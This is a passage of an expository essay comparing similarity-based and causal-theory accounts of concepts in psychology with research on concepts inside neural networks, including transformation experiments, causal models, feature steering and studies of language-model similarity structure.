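# Causal theory and similarity in the concepts of neural networks

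## Two accounts of what a concept is

In psychology, a concept is the mental representation that lets a person treat different things as members of one kind. Someone who has the concept of an apple can recognise an apple they have never seen before, name it, and expect it to bruise if it falls. Psychologists disagree about what this representation contains. On one account, it records what members of the kind are like, and a new thing belongs if it is similar enough to them. On the other, it also contains a small causal theory, a set of beliefs about what makes a thing the kind it is and what produces its visible features. The two accounts agree about most ordinary cases, because an animal that looks like a skunk usually is one. They can differ when an experimenter separates an animal's appearance from whatever normally produces it.

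The same dispute also arises over neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting many numerical weights until their outputs fit their training data. It mainly concerns language models, which learn by predicting text. Some researchers hold that these networks contain only similarities. Others argue that a sufficiently capable network must have learned causal structure. A third group doubts the contrast itself, since learning which features vary together may be enough to produce concepts that behave like theories. The dispute matters in practice because developers would like to oversee a model by reading concepts such as truth from its internal activity. That works only if the reading stays accurate when the usual correlations no longer hold.

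### Similarity to known cases

Philosophers since Plato and Aristotle had mostly taken a concept to be a definition, a set of conditions that all members of a kind meet and nothing else does. "Triangle" can be defined this way, but most everyday words cannot. Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that games share no defining feature and resemble one another only in overlapping ways, as members of a family do. Experiments then showed that people treat membership as a matter of degree. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on categorization reports that people judge a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. People are also quicker to confirm that a typical member belongs to a category. Typicality affects inference too. People who are told that robins have more potassium in their blood than humans do readily extend the fact to all birds, but they hesitate when told the same about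 penguins. A definition of "bird" cannot explain these differences, because every bird meets it equally well.

Prototype theory explains these effects by proposing that people store a summary of each kind. They classify a new thing by how closely it resembles the summary, and typical members resemble it most. In 1968, Michael Posner and Steven Keele tested the idea with patterns of dots. They made several distorted versions of each original pattern and taught people to sort the distortions without showing them the originals. Afterwards, people sorted the unseen originals better than new distortions, and almost as well as the distortions from their training. They seemed to have extracted the central pattern. For real kinds, the summary is more plausibly the set of features that many members share, such as being small, flying and singing for birds. It can hardly be a plain average, since a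 robin is not an average bird.

Exemplar theory does without the summary. People remember individual cases, and they classify a new thing by its similarity to all of them together. The psychologist Robert Nosofsky gave the theory its standard mathematical form. Each remembered case is a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and the distance between two cases grows with the differences between their features. Similarity falls off exponentially with distance:

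similarity(x, y) = exp(−c × distance(x, y))

The constant c sets how steep the fall is. The chance that a person puts x in category A is then a ratio:

P(A | x) = (summed similarity of x to the remembered members of A) ÷ (summed similarity of x to the remembered members of all categories)

A case that occurred ten times in training counts ten times in both sums.

This rule can also explain results like those of Posner and Keele, where people do well on a central case that they have never met, as Nosofsky showed in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*. He reanalysed an experiment in which people had learned to assign descriptions of club members (age, education, marital status) to two clubs. The most typical member of each club never appeared in training, yet people classified it with the greatest confidence. They were surest of having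 seen certain descriptions that had appeared often. Earlier researchers had concluded that people store an abstraction as well as the instances. Nosofsky fitted the exemplar rule with a single free parameter, which made each mismatching feature cut similarity to about 12% of its value. The rule then gave the unseen typical member an 86.5% chance of being assigned to its own club, against 78% for the frequent training cases, because those cases are more similar to members of the rival club. Nosofsky took total similarity to everything in memory as the basis of recognition. It was 14.9 for the frequent cases and 5.5 for the typical ones, which matches the order of people's recognition judgments. Good performance on an unseen central case is therefore no evidence that people form a prototype, although Nosofsky fitted averages over many people, so some of them may still have formed one.

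The difference between prototypes and exemplars matters little to the dispute with the theory account, because both give a concept a similarity structure, in which membership and inference depend on how many weighted features things share. Machine learning uses the same mathematics. *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts* (Otsuka, 2024) connects the two psychological theories with the vector spaces of neural networks. In these spaces, a word or an image is a list of numbers, and things with similar meanings lie close together. A concept is a cluster, often with no sharp edge. But a psychologist who builds a similarity model must choose the features in advance, whereas a network constructs its own dimensions during training, and these usually have no meaning that anyone can name.

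### Concepts as small theories

A similarity account needs a list of features and a weight for each, and in 1985 Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued that similarity alone cannot supply these. Wings, beaks and feathers seem to belong together in the concept of a bird in a way that eyes, feet and skin do not, though birds have all of them just as reliably. Wings help to tell birds from other animals and eyes do not, which a defender of similarity could use to explain the difference, but the weights also change with the subject. People judge grey to be more like white than black for hair, but more like black than white for clouds, so their judgement must depend on something other than the three colours. Murphy and Medin proposed that it depends on knowledge of how features are related, such as the knowledge that wings make flight possible.

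Similarity is still useful despite this objection. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) argued in *Respects for similarity* that comparing two things helps determine the respects in which they are similar, so the weights need not all come from outside the comparison. But a comparison process that picks out relevant features doesn't explain why those features occur together in the world. The theory account explains this better.

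On the causal account, people believe that some features of a kind cause others. *Psychological essentialism* (Medin and Ortony, 1989) gave this idea a widely used form. People tend to treat the members of a kind as sharing a hidden nature that causes their visible features, even when they have no idea what that nature is. Their belief in an essence is then a placeholder for something unknown. A child may be sure that something inside a skunk makes it a skunk without having heard of genes. This is a claim about how people think, so it would hold even if species had no essences.

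On the causal view, classifying something is like diagnosing it. A doctor reasons from a rash back to the infection behind it, and a person who sees stripes reasons back to the nature that produces them. If people classify this way, an observable feature should count for more when the category's defining features cause it than when it merely accompanies them. Rehder and Kim (2009) tested this prediction and found that it held. A plain similarity rule does not predict this result, though it could reproduce it if someone raised the weight of the caused features by hand.

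Otsuka compares the theory account with a proposal by the nineteenth-century philosopher Hermann Lotze, who objected to treating a concept as a sum of marks, or features, S = a + b + c. Cherries and raw meat are both red, juicy and edible, but "red juicy food" is hardly a natural concept. Lotze preferred S = F(a, b, c), where F is a relation by which the features constrain one another, as an animal's way of breathing must suit its way of moving. This captures much of what a theory does, including which combinations of features are possible, but it lacks the direction that a concept needs to represent causes. A rule that flying animals have lungs rather than gills does not determine whether flight explains the lungs, the lungs explain flight, or some third thing explains both.

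### Observing and intervening

A causal graph is a diagram in which each variable is a point and an arrow runs from a cause to its direct effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains the arrows through interventions. An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding its usual causes and leaving every other mechanism as it was. On a gas grill, the knob and the igniter normally control the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. Someone who pours in kerosene and lights it with a match has intervened on the flame. This cooks the meat but does not turn the knob. On the graph, the intervention deletes the arrows into the flame and keeps the arrows out of it, so changes travel only from causes to effects.

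The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes observing a variable's value from setting it. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y given that someone has observed X to have the value x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y given that someone has set X to x. The two probabilities can differ even when the statistics are known with certainty.

Take a forest that contains only skunks and raccoons, in these proportions:

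| | Striped | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Skunk | 45% | 5% |
| Raccoon | 5% | 45% |

Half the animals have stripes, and 45 out of every 50 striped animals are skunks. Someone who sees stripes should be 90% confident that the animal is a skunk. Now suppose someone catches an animal at random, without looking at it, and paints stripes on it. How likely is it to be a skunk?

If an animal's kind causes its stripes, the arrow runs from kind to stripes. Painting stripes on an animal deletes that arrow, so the stripes no longer carry any information about its kind. The probability that a painted animal is a skunk is then the share of skunks in the forest, so P(skunk | do(stripes)) = 50%. Suppose instead that stripes made an animal a skunk, much as a stamp makes a letter prepaid. The arrow would then run from stripes to kind, and painting would leave it in place. Nine out of ten painted animals would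 be skunks, whatever they were before, so P(skunk | do(stripes)) = 90%.

Both graphs fit the table exactly. In one, half the animals are skunks, and stripes appear on 90% of skunks and 10% of raccoons. In the other, half the animals have stripes, and 90% of striped animals and 10% of plain ones are skunks. Both give the same four percentages, so observation alone can't favour one graph over the other, but painting an animal can.

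The exemplar rule gives the same answer to both questions because its formula includes an animal's features but not how they came about, so natural and painted stripes count the same. With stripes as the only feature and a hundred remembered animals in the proportions of the table, the rule gives a striped animal about an 81% chance of being a skunk if a mismatch cuts similarity to 12%, and close to 90% if a mismatch cuts it further.

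A third graph, in which a hidden variable causes both the kind and the stripes, also fits the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this pattern with a woman whose occasional potassium deficiency both makes her eat bananas and gives her migraines. Her chance of a migraine is about 65% on days when she happens to eat a banana, but 26% if she deliberately eats one, the same as if she deliberately abstains. Psychological essentialism has a graph of this shape, in which a hidden nature causes both an animal's stripes and its smell, so the two occur together although neither causes the other. Painting stripes on an animal does not distinguish a hidden common cause from an arrow that runs from kind to stripes, since both predict 50%. Distinguishing them would require an intervention on the kind itself.

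A learner that only observes can sometimes recover the direction of a cause from correlations, but it needs favourable conditions or assumptions that the data do not contain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when variables have a fixed set of values, such as striped or plain, and nothing is assumed about how causes combine, probabilities narrow the causal graph only to a group of graphs that imply the same independences. When variables are continuous, effects are linear, and the random disturbances are independent and do not follow the bell curve, probabilities alone can determine the whole graph, provided that it omits no common cause.

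In a transformation test, the experimenter tells a story about an intervention that changes an animal or object's appearance, function or insides, then asks what kind of thing it now is. The psychologist Frank Keil, for example, described raccoons that doctors had made to look like skunks. Someone who judges by surface features will tend to say "skunk", while someone who thinks an animal's kind causes its markings will still say "raccoon". But a painted raccoon still has a raccoon's parents, teeth and bones, so a similarity account that gives those features enough weight also predicts "raccoon". The answer is evidence about causal beliefs only to the extent that the experimenter has ruled out this explanation by similarity.

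### What a concept can be in a network

Researchers can't reliably learn a network's concepts by asking it, so they use the word "concept" for several things they can measure. These all play the same role, which is to make a model treat a range of inputs as one kind.

Researchers can infer a model's concepts from patterns in its answers. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, language models rate robins as more typical birds than penguins and generalise a new property more readily from robins, even though they learn almost entirely from text and have no special built-in machinery for categories. Typicality effects like these led psychologists to similarity accounts of concepts. But they do little to decide between the two accounts in a network, because a model with a causal theory of birds could also rate robins as typical.

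A concept can also be a direction in activation space. When a network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. If the activations move in a particular direction whenever an input involves a certain thing, that direction is a candidate for the network's concept of that thing. Researchers call such a direction a feature, using the word more narrowly than psychologists do. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a well-known feature that researchers at the AI company Anthropic found in its model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It became active for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and for pictures of it. A feature for bridges or famous landmarks would also do this, so the researchers checked that only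 the Golden Gate Bridge produced the feature's strongest activations.

Even so, a feature can track the bridge without the network using it. A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, may read off truth from a direction that plays no part in the model's answers, or from one that tracks something that usually accompanies truth. Many researchers therefore also require that altering the feature change the output. The Anthropic team held the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form. Claude normally replies that it has none, but this time it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." For Beckmann and Queloz, this sensitivity shows that the model uses the feature to produce its output and that the feature is more than a passive correlate. The setting is far outside normal operation, so the experiment is better evidence that the feature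 can steer the output than of how much it normally contributes.

Researchers often describe such a feature as causal, which can suggest two claims, neither of which implies the other. The first is that the feature has causal effects inside the network, meaning that do(feature = high) changes the network's output. The second is that the network represents causal relations in the world, meaning that something in it encodes whether kind produces stripes or stripes produce kind.

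An imaginary network that has learned only the forest table illustrates the gap. One of its internal units becomes active when the input mentions stripes, and that unit drives the answer "skunk". Switching the unit on produces "skunk" and switching it off produces "raccoon", so the unit clearly has a causal role in the network. But the network represents no causal direction, so it will give a painted animal the same 90% that it gives any striped one. Conversely, a network might answer correctly about painted animals through a computation so spread out that altering any single feature barely affects it.

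Steering therefore cannot show whether a network's concepts have causal structure in the sense that psychologists disagreed about. To test that, the input has to describe an intervention, such as someone changing a raccoon's stripes with paint, and the model has to work out which of the animal's other features change as a result and which stay the same.

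## The psychological tests and how people answer them

In his 1989 transformation study, Keil told the stories to kindergartners (average age 5.8), second graders (7.6) and fourth graders (9.9). In the raccoon story, doctors shaved and dyed the animal until it was black with a white stripe, and gave it a supply of foul-smelling liquid. In another, they sawed the handle, spout and base off a coffeepot, cut a window in it, attached a little stick and filled it with bird food.

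JoVE, a publisher of filmed laboratory methods, has restaged the study with sixteen stories. Half are about natural kinds, such as animals and minerals, and half are about artefacts. The researcher shows the child pictures from before and after the operation, then asks a question such as "After the operation, was this a coffeepot or a birdfeeder?" The child scores 1 for saying that the thing has changed kind, 2 for being undecided, and 3 for saying that it is still what it was.

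Scores for artefacts average about 1.25 at every age, so almost all children accept that the coffeepot has become a bird feeder. Scores for animals rise with age. Kindergartners tend to call the altered raccoon a skunk or can't decide, while fourth graders call it a raccoon. Children also come to judge that altered minerals and other inanimate natural kinds are still what they were, but this develops more slowly.

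The older children had not just learned to answer that operations change nothing, or they would have said the same about the coffeepot. But the two stories differ in more than whether they are about an animal or an artifact. The coffeepot lost its function along with its appearance, whereas the raccoon kept its organs and its parents. The results don't show which of these differences led the older children to treat the two cases differently.

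### Changed insides and foster parents

Gelman and Wellman (1991), in *Insides and essences*, argued that Keil's question was too hard for young children because choosing between two identities is harder than judging whether a change affects identity at all. Keil also had no story in which an animal's insides changed while its outside stayed the same. Gelman and Wellman asked 17 four-year-olds and 14 five-year-olds to imagine removing the inside of something, such as a dog's blood and bones or a car's motor, or its outermost layer, such as the dog's fur or the car's paint.

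When a dog or a car lost its insides, children said 72% of the time that it was no longer a dog or a car, compared with 35% when it lost its outer layer. They also said so 12% of the time after an irrelevant change, such as the dog standing up, which shows how often they answered "no" for no good reason. The gap between insides and outer layer was wider when children were asked whether the thing could still do what it normally does. They said 92% of the time that it couldn't without its insides, and 29% of the time that it couldn't without its outer layer. For jars and other containers, they thought neither change mattered much.

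These answers show that four-year-olds already count hidden parts among the important features of a thing. They are weaker evidence that children reason about causes. A dog without blood and bones has lost far more of its features than a dog without fur, so a similarity account also predicts that removing the insides matters more. The containers don't help to decide between the two accounts, since nobody would list jam as a feature of a jar. A result for chromosomes is harder to explain by similarity. *Metamorphosis* (Hampton, Estes and Simmons, 2007) describes a 1989 study by Michelle Barton and Lloyd Komatsu, in which people said that an animal with a horse's chromosomes was a horse whatever it looked like, and that a horse whose chromosomes had changed was no longer a horse. A similarity account can explain this only if people give chromosomes more weight than all the visible features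 together, and the obvious reason to do so is a belief that chromosomes produce those features.

Gelman and Wellman also tested whether children expect an animal to have a nature that does not show yet. Four-year-olds heard about Edith, a calf who went to live on a pig farm just after birth. The pigs took care of her, and she never saw another cow. The experimenter asked whether Edith would grow up to moo or oink, and whether her tail would be straight or curly. *Childhood Essentialism*, a later review by Gelman, reports that by age four or five, children tend to choose the traits of the birth parents in such stories. They can't get the answer from a picture of the newborn, because newborn animals show few adult features.

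However, the experimenter had told the children that Edith was a cow. A child who only associates cows with mooing, and has no belief about what makes them moo, would give the same answer. This worry fits Gelman's review, which reports that young children draw sophisticated conclusions when a trusted adult tells them what kind of thing something is, but usually rely on surface cues such as shape when they have to form the category themselves.

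### Separating similarity from membership

In 1989, Lance Rips tested whether people classify by similarity alone. If they do, then when something becomes more similar to an insect, people should judge it more likely to be one. In his best-known story, toxic waste changes a bird-like creature until it looks and acts like an insect. It then mates with one of its original kind and has bird-like young. Participants rated the creature as more similar to an insect and more typical of insects, but slightly more likely to be a bird.

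A second version replaced the accident with normal development. Bird-like creatures called sorps grow up into insect-like creatures called doons, whose young are again sorps. Participants judged the young sorp more similar to a bird but more likely to be an insect, much as a tadpole is a young frog. The two ratings had also differed in the accident version, but in the opposite direction, so the difference depended on what had caused the change.

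Similarity theorists have a better answer to Rips's other examples. In one, he asked people to imagine a round object halfway in size between the largest US quarter and the smallest pizza they had seen. They thought it was about equally similar to both but more likely to be a pizza. Hampton (2000) replied in *The Role of Similarity in Natural Categorization* that quarters vary very little in size and pizzas vary a lot, so a difference in diameter should count more heavily against a quarter. People can learn this by looking at coins and pizzas, without any theory of how coins are made. In an experiment by Lisbeth Fried and Keith Holyoak, people learned to recognise the abstract pictures of two painters, one more variable than the other. They assigned pictures that were equally distant from both painters' work to the more variable painter. Other researchers have had trouble repeating the pizza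 result.

Hampton found the story of the altered bird more convincing, because the cause of the change affected people's answers. But even here, the answers depend a lot on what people take "similar" to mean. Robert Goldstone gave people Rips's stories and asked which species the animal was more like, using all the information they had. Their judgments of similarity then agreed with their judgments of membership. When Charles Kalish asked how typical an animal was "biologically speaking", the gap between typicality and membership shrank or disappeared. People seem to judge similarity mainly by appearance unless told otherwise, so Rips's result counts more against similarity in looks than against similarity in every respect.

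### Giving more weight to causes

A similarity account that includes every respect in which things can be alike still needs to weight them, and the causal view offers a rule for setting the weights. In *Causal status as a determinant of feature centrality*, Ahn and colleagues (2000) proposed that a feature matters more to category membership than the features it causes. Suppose that animals called roobans eat sweet fruit, which makes their feet sticky, and that sticky feet help them climb trees. An animal that lacks only the first feature, eating sweet fruit, should then seem a worse rooban than one that lacks only sticky feet, and an animal that lacks only the ability to climb should seem the best of the three.

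Ahn and colleagues taught people new categories with three features linked in such a chain, and the ratings followed this order. They called this the causal status effect. It also appeared when people sorted objects freely, and its size depended on how plausible the causal links were. The effect was weaker when people judged similarity. Ahn and Dennis, in *Dissociation Between Categorization And Similarity Judgment*, likewise found that causes outweigh their effects more strongly in classification than in similarity judgements. Rips's two ratings could therefore differ simply because people consult the same features for both but weigh them differently.

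A weight attached to each feature separately still can't represent which features belong together. Rehder, in *Causal Categorization with Bayes Nets*, dealt with this by making membership depend on the whole combination. In his causal-model theory, people think an object a better member of a category the more likely the category's causal mechanisms are to produce an object with those features:

rating(X) = K × P(X | the category's causal model)

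The constant K only converts the probability into a rating from 0 to 100. The probability itself depends on three numbers:

- c is the chance that a feature which causes others is present.
- m is the chance that a cause, when present, brings about its effect.
- b is the chance that something outside the model brings about the effect.

If the cause is present, the effect is missing only when both the cause and the background fail to produce it. The effect therefore occurs with probability 1 − (1 − m)(1 − b). If the cause is absent, the effect occurs with probability b.

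Rehder's example is that birds nest in trees because they can fly. Let c = 0.7, m = 0.8 and b = 0.1. A bird that flies then nests in trees with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82, and a flightless bird does so with probability 0.1. The four possible birds have these probabilities:

| | Nests in trees | Nests elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Flies | 0.7 × 0.82 = 0.574 | 0.7 × 0.18 = 0.126 |
| Does not fly | 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.030 | 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.270 |

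A flightless bird that nests on the ground, like an ostrich, is nine times as probable as a flightless bird that nests in trees, so under the theory it is the better example of a bird. A prototype that adds up typical features ranks the tree-nester higher because it has one more typical feature.

To test the theory, Rehder taught 108 students about invented kinds such as Lake Victoria Shrimp, each with four features. A third read that the first feature caused the other three, a third read that the first three caused the fourth, and the rest read nothing about causes. None of the students saw any examples. They then rated all sixteen combinations of present and absent features.

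Students who had read that one feature caused the other three gave an average rating of 39.4 to a shrimp with all three effects but without their cause, and 60.0 to a shrimp with none of the four features. Students who knew of no causal links between the features rated the same two shrimps at 67.6 and 70.7, so the large difference in the first group came from what they had read about causes.

Rehder's results from students who had learned of three causes and one effect are evidence against a simpler explanation, that people give a higher rating for every linked pair of features that are both present or both absent, regardless of which causes which. When the effect was present, the students' average ratings were about 26 with none of its causes, 57 with one, 74 with two and 91 with all three. The first cause raised the rating by about 31 points, and each further cause raised it by about 17.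 This makes sense if one cause is enough to explain the effect, but a rule that ignores the direction of causation does not predict it.

Rehder's formula uses only the probability of each combination of features and includes no interventions. A learner that had memorised how often each combination occurs would therefore give the same ratings without representing any causes. The students had seen no animals, so they had no frequencies to memorise. Instead, they read a few sentences about mechanisms and worked out which combinations to expect.

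### How many people answer like essentialists

The average ratings of membership that Rips reported were close to the middle of the scale. This could mean that everyone was unsure, or that people were sure of opposite answers. To find out which, Hampton and colleagues wrote sixteen similar stories and examined each participant's answers separately. In one story, an animal that looked and acted like a hummingbird came to look and act like a bee, either through an accidental mutation or by growing up, and its young resembled hummingbirds.

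In the first experiment, the average ratings resembled those of Rips. On a scale from 1 for the old kind to 10 for the new one, mutated animals scored 8.5 for typicality and 4.8 for membership. But the 4.8 was mostly an average of people who disagreed. Of the 32 students, 20 consistently said the mutated animal was still what it had been, and the other 12 consistently said it had changed kind.

These students had rated both typicality and membership, and people who answer two questions about the same story may assume that the experimenter wants two different answers. So in the second experiment, each student answered only one kind of question. In the third, students chose a category for each animal before and after the change, and some read stories that didn't mention the animal's offspring.

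| What the students judged | Students | Mutated animal keeps its kind | Kind changes with appearance | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality and membership | 32 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Membership only | 32 | 8 | 19 | 5 |
| Kind before and after the change | 46 | 6 | 37 | 3 |
| The same, with no mention of young | 47 | 1 | 46 | 0 |

Rips predicted that a mutated animal would keep its kind and that an immature one would already belong to the adult kind. Only 7 of the 110 students who read about the young and judged membership answered in that pattern. Hampton and colleagues expected the third experiment to produce more essentialist answers because it drew attention to the change of kind, and they could not explain why it produced fewer. The students in that experiment came from a different university and answered on a computer instead of on paper, which may have affected the results.

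Hampton and colleagues think that most of these students were reasoning about causes rather than judging by looks, though not about a single unchanging essence. On their view, which they call causal homeostasis, a kind depends on connected processes that maintain an animal's appearance and behaviour. Toxic waste enters the body and works from the inside, so an animal that now behaves like a bee may well have the internal processes of a bee. One student reasoned that a giraffe's behaviour depends on its long neck, so a giraffe that had lost its long neck was more likely to be a camel. Students were also less confident that an animal had changed kind when they knew that its young had not changed, which suggests that they took the young into account even when they decided that the animal had changed kind.

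This reading removes much of the apparent conflict with Keil. Toxic waste may change an animal's insides while dye does not, so the same person can consistently call the dyed raccoon a raccoon and the mutated hummingbird a bee. But the students' written explanations only partly support this reading. In the first experiment, 10 of the 12 students who accepted that the animal's kind had changed mentioned its young or the cause of the change at least once. In the second, about half of the students who accepted the change mentioned only appearance and behaviour. Hampton and colleagues accept that the answers alone would also fit people who call an animal by the name of whatever it most resembles, although they doubt that this happened.

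In *Is Identity Essentialism a Fundamental Feature of Human Cognition?*, Machery, Olivola and colleagues (2023) tested 1,723 people in three studies, the first in ten countries. The share of essentialist answers differed dramatically between cultures, and it also varied with education, the choice of story and the wording of the question. In her review, Gelman defends a narrower claim. She treats an essence as a placeholder, which she distinguishes from the definitional essentialism that Machery and colleagues studied. She reports that people across the world treat animal kinds as having essences, while cultures differ widely over social groups. She also accepts that the signs of essentialism need not occur together. For instance, children of six to eight who learn that a trait is inborn do not conclude that it can't change.

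### What a thing is for

The philosophers David Rose and Shaun Nichols argue that people take a thing's essence to be at least partly its purpose, so that a bee is a bee because it makes honey and pollinates flowers. They call this view teleological essentialism. The usual view is that people take an essence to be a hidden cause, such as DNA. In *Teleological Essentialism* (2020), Rose and Nichols began by asking 40 people for the "true purpose" of various things. Most said that vultures are for eating dead animals and that hummingbirds are for pollinating flowers.

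Other participants read about scientists who had reshaped and painted a vulture until it looked like a hummingbird. In one version it still ate only dead animals, and in the other it only pollinated flowers. People were much more inclined to call it a hummingbird in the second version, although it looked the same in both. Purpose also affected their answers about a hot plate altered to look like a clock and a piece of the mineral magnetite altered to look like coal.

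A second experiment replaced a hummingbird's insides with a vulture's but left its appearance unchanged. People were again more likely to say that it was still a hummingbird if it kept pollinating flowers. The article reports identical statistics for this question and for a check on whether the purpose had changed, so one set is probably a copying error, but the result agrees with the first experiment. Rose and Nichols conclude that something can remain the same kind of thing after all its insides are replaced if it keeps its purpose. However, every animal in the experiment had new insides, so the experiment did not measure how much the insides mattered.

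In *Teleological essentialism across development*, Rose, Jaramillo and colleagues varied purpose and appearance separately. They told 40 children aged 4 to 12 about doctors who worked on animals such as bees. When only the purpose changed, so that the bee now spun webs, the odds that a child called it the same animal fell to about a fifth of what they were with no change. When only the appearance changed, they fell to about a seventh. The two effects were too close for the researchers to tell which was larger. They had planned to test 60 children, but the pandemic stopped them early.

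Someone who believes in causal essences can reply that behaviour is evidence about causes. If an animal still pollinates flowers after an operation, it presumably still has whatever makes hummingbirds do so. The philosopher Eleonore Neufeld has questioned whether transformation tests support teleological essentialism. Rose and colleagues answer that these tests are among the main evidence for any kind of essentialism, so rejecting them weakens the causal view too. That is a fair point, but causal essentialists can keep the tests and treat the animal's behaviour as evidence of what is inside it.

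Rose and Nichols, in *Explanation by essence*, therefore asked people instead why animals and tools have their most important features. For animals such as skunks and bees, people mentioned purposes far more often than genes or other underlying causes. They did mention DNA to explain differences between members of one species, and they preferred underlying causes for some substances, such as lead and oxygen. So people know about underlying causes and use them selectively. Still, the question "why does it have those features?" invites an answer about usefulness, and a person can explain a skunk's smell by its use in defence while believing that genes make the animal a skunk.

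If Rose and Nichols are right, a graph with one hidden cause and many effects is an incomplete picture of how people think about animals. A purpose limits which features would make sense, but it doesn't produce them in the way that genes do. A tool for opening bottles, for example, could be hand-held or mounted on a wall. The view also offers another explanation of people's answers about Keil's coffeepot, which had gained a new purpose as well as a new shape.

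### Comparing a network with people

People answer these stories differently. A network that classifies the altered raccoon as a skunk matches many five-year-olds but differs from most nine-year-olds. If it classifies a mutated hummingbird as a bee, it matches 80% of the students in one of Hampton's experiments and 38% of those in another, though both groups read the same stories. A fair comparison therefore needs people of a known age and background who answered the same questions as the network, with the same wording and the same number of questions about each story.

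Most of the students in Hampton's first experiment followed one of four patterns across all sixteen stories. A network that rated every mutated animal at 4.8 would match the experiment's mean but resemble few of the students. A network should also show such patterns, in roughly the same proportions, when researchers give it all sixteen stories as they would give them to one person.

Comparing answers to different versions of a story is more informative than looking at any single answer. Students were less likely to say that an animal had kept its kind when the story didn't mention that its young were unchanged, and people were more likely to say so when the animal kept its purpose. If a network answers like a person, its answers should shift in the same directions by similar amounts. Invented kinds are especially useful for testing this because a language model can't rely on familiar examples.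 Keil's raccoon may appear many times in its training data, but to rate an unfamiliar shrimp as Rehder's students did, the model has to use the description of what causes what.

A network could meet all these conditions without having causal structure in every case, because people don't always use causes. Some of Hampton's students apparently judged by appearance alone, and a similarity rule would reproduce their answers exactly. A network that reasoned correctly about every intervention would match those students' answers less closely than one that sometimes judged by appearance.

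## The case that networks learn only similarities

Some researchers argue that a network can imitate people's answers to such stories without representing causes. Training rewards a language model for predicting text. If that teaches it only which things tend to occur together, its concepts will be organized by similarity, however large the model becomes. On this view, when the model answers a causal question correctly, that is because people have already written the answer down.

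### What prediction rewards

At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every possible next word, and training makes the words that actually follow more probable. Multiplied together, these probabilities give the probability of the whole text:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A model that did this perfectly would have learned the joint distribution of its training text, meaning how often each sequence of words occurs. In *LLM Cannot Discover Causality*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) contrast the language model's formula, which conditions each word on every earlier word, with a causal graph's formula, which multiplies the probabilities of each variable given only its direct causes. Suppose rain makes the ground wet and wet ground makes people walk carefully. Once someone knows the ground is wet, knowing that it rained doesn't help them predict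 how people will walk, so the causal formula leaves rain out of that prediction. The language model's formula still includes the word "rain", which can affect the prediction. Wu and colleagues also report that models' answers about causes in a passage depend on word order, irrelevant detail and how far apart the two events appear in the text.

The contrast between the formulas proves less than suggested, because the word-by-word formula holds for every distribution, including one that a causal mechanism produced. The formula allows the prediction to depend on the rain but doesn't require it to. A model that had learned the independence would give the same probability whether or not the text mentioned rain. A better argument is that even a perfectly learned distribution doesn't determine the causes, as in the example of the skunks and raccoons in the forest. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues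 (2020) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that this is normally the case.

The causal hierarchy divides questions into three layers. The first two are seeing and doing, which Pearl writes as P(Y | X = x) and P(Y | do(X = x)). The third, imagining, concerns what would have happened otherwise, such as whether someone's headache would have gone away without the aspirin they took. A structural causal model, a set of equations that computes each variable from its causes and some random background factors, determines the answers in all three layers. The causal hierarchy theorem states that the answers in one layer almost never settle those in the next, meaning that a structural causal model picked at random has zero probability of being an exception. Between seeing and doing there are no exceptions, because for any causal model, another one produces the same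 observations but gives different results under some intervention.

One of their examples shows how this can happen. In a group of patients, half take a treatment and half recover. Recovery is equally common with and without the treatment, so each of the four combinations of treatment and recovery makes up a quarter of the group. The treatment may do nothing, in which case half would still recover if everyone took it. Or the patients who neither took it nor recovered may all have recovered with it, in which case treating everyone would raise recovery to three quarters. More observations can't distinguish these possibilities, because the patients who would benefit never take the treatment.

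Observation can also make a harmful drug look helpful. In another example, 74% of the patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Yet only 25% would survive if everyone took it, compared with 40% if nobody did. Doctors mostly prescribe the drug for high blood pressure, which in this imaginary population occurs only in people with a natural resistance to the disease.

The theorem concerns what observations contain, so a bigger network or more data of the same sort would not overcome the limit, but added assumptions can. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that they have not proved causal inference impossible, since a learner who already knows part of the causal graph can often work out the effect of an intervention from observations. The theorem does not settle whether a network's design or training gives it useful assumptions. It therefore shows that good prediction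 does not guarantee causal structure, which is a weaker claim than that a network has only similarities.

### A space of similarities

Networks do learn similarities, and the best evidence comes from comparing them with people. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Meta's Llama 3 70B supply the word for descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite", each time after showing it examples of other descriptions with their words. With 24 examples, the model gave the exact word 89% of the time. The researchers took the activations behind each answer as the model's representation of the concept and measured how similar these representations were to one another.

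The similarities had a correlation of 0.78 with people's ratings of how similar pairs of words are, compared with 0.46 for FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. The similarities also correctly predicted, 52% of the time, which of three pictured objects people would choose as the odd one out, compared with 33% for random guessing. The arrangement of concepts hardly depended on which examples came first. The arrangement that the model formed after 24 examples had a correlation of 0.97 with the one it formed after 120.

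An earlier study found less stability in large language models. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, estimated the similarities among 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians in three ways. People listed the features of each thing, chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, or rated the similarity of pairs from 1 to 7. The feature lists came from Dutch speakers in Belgium and the other answers from English speakers in the United States, yet the three estimates agreed well, with distances in one accounting for 72% to 96% of the variation in another.

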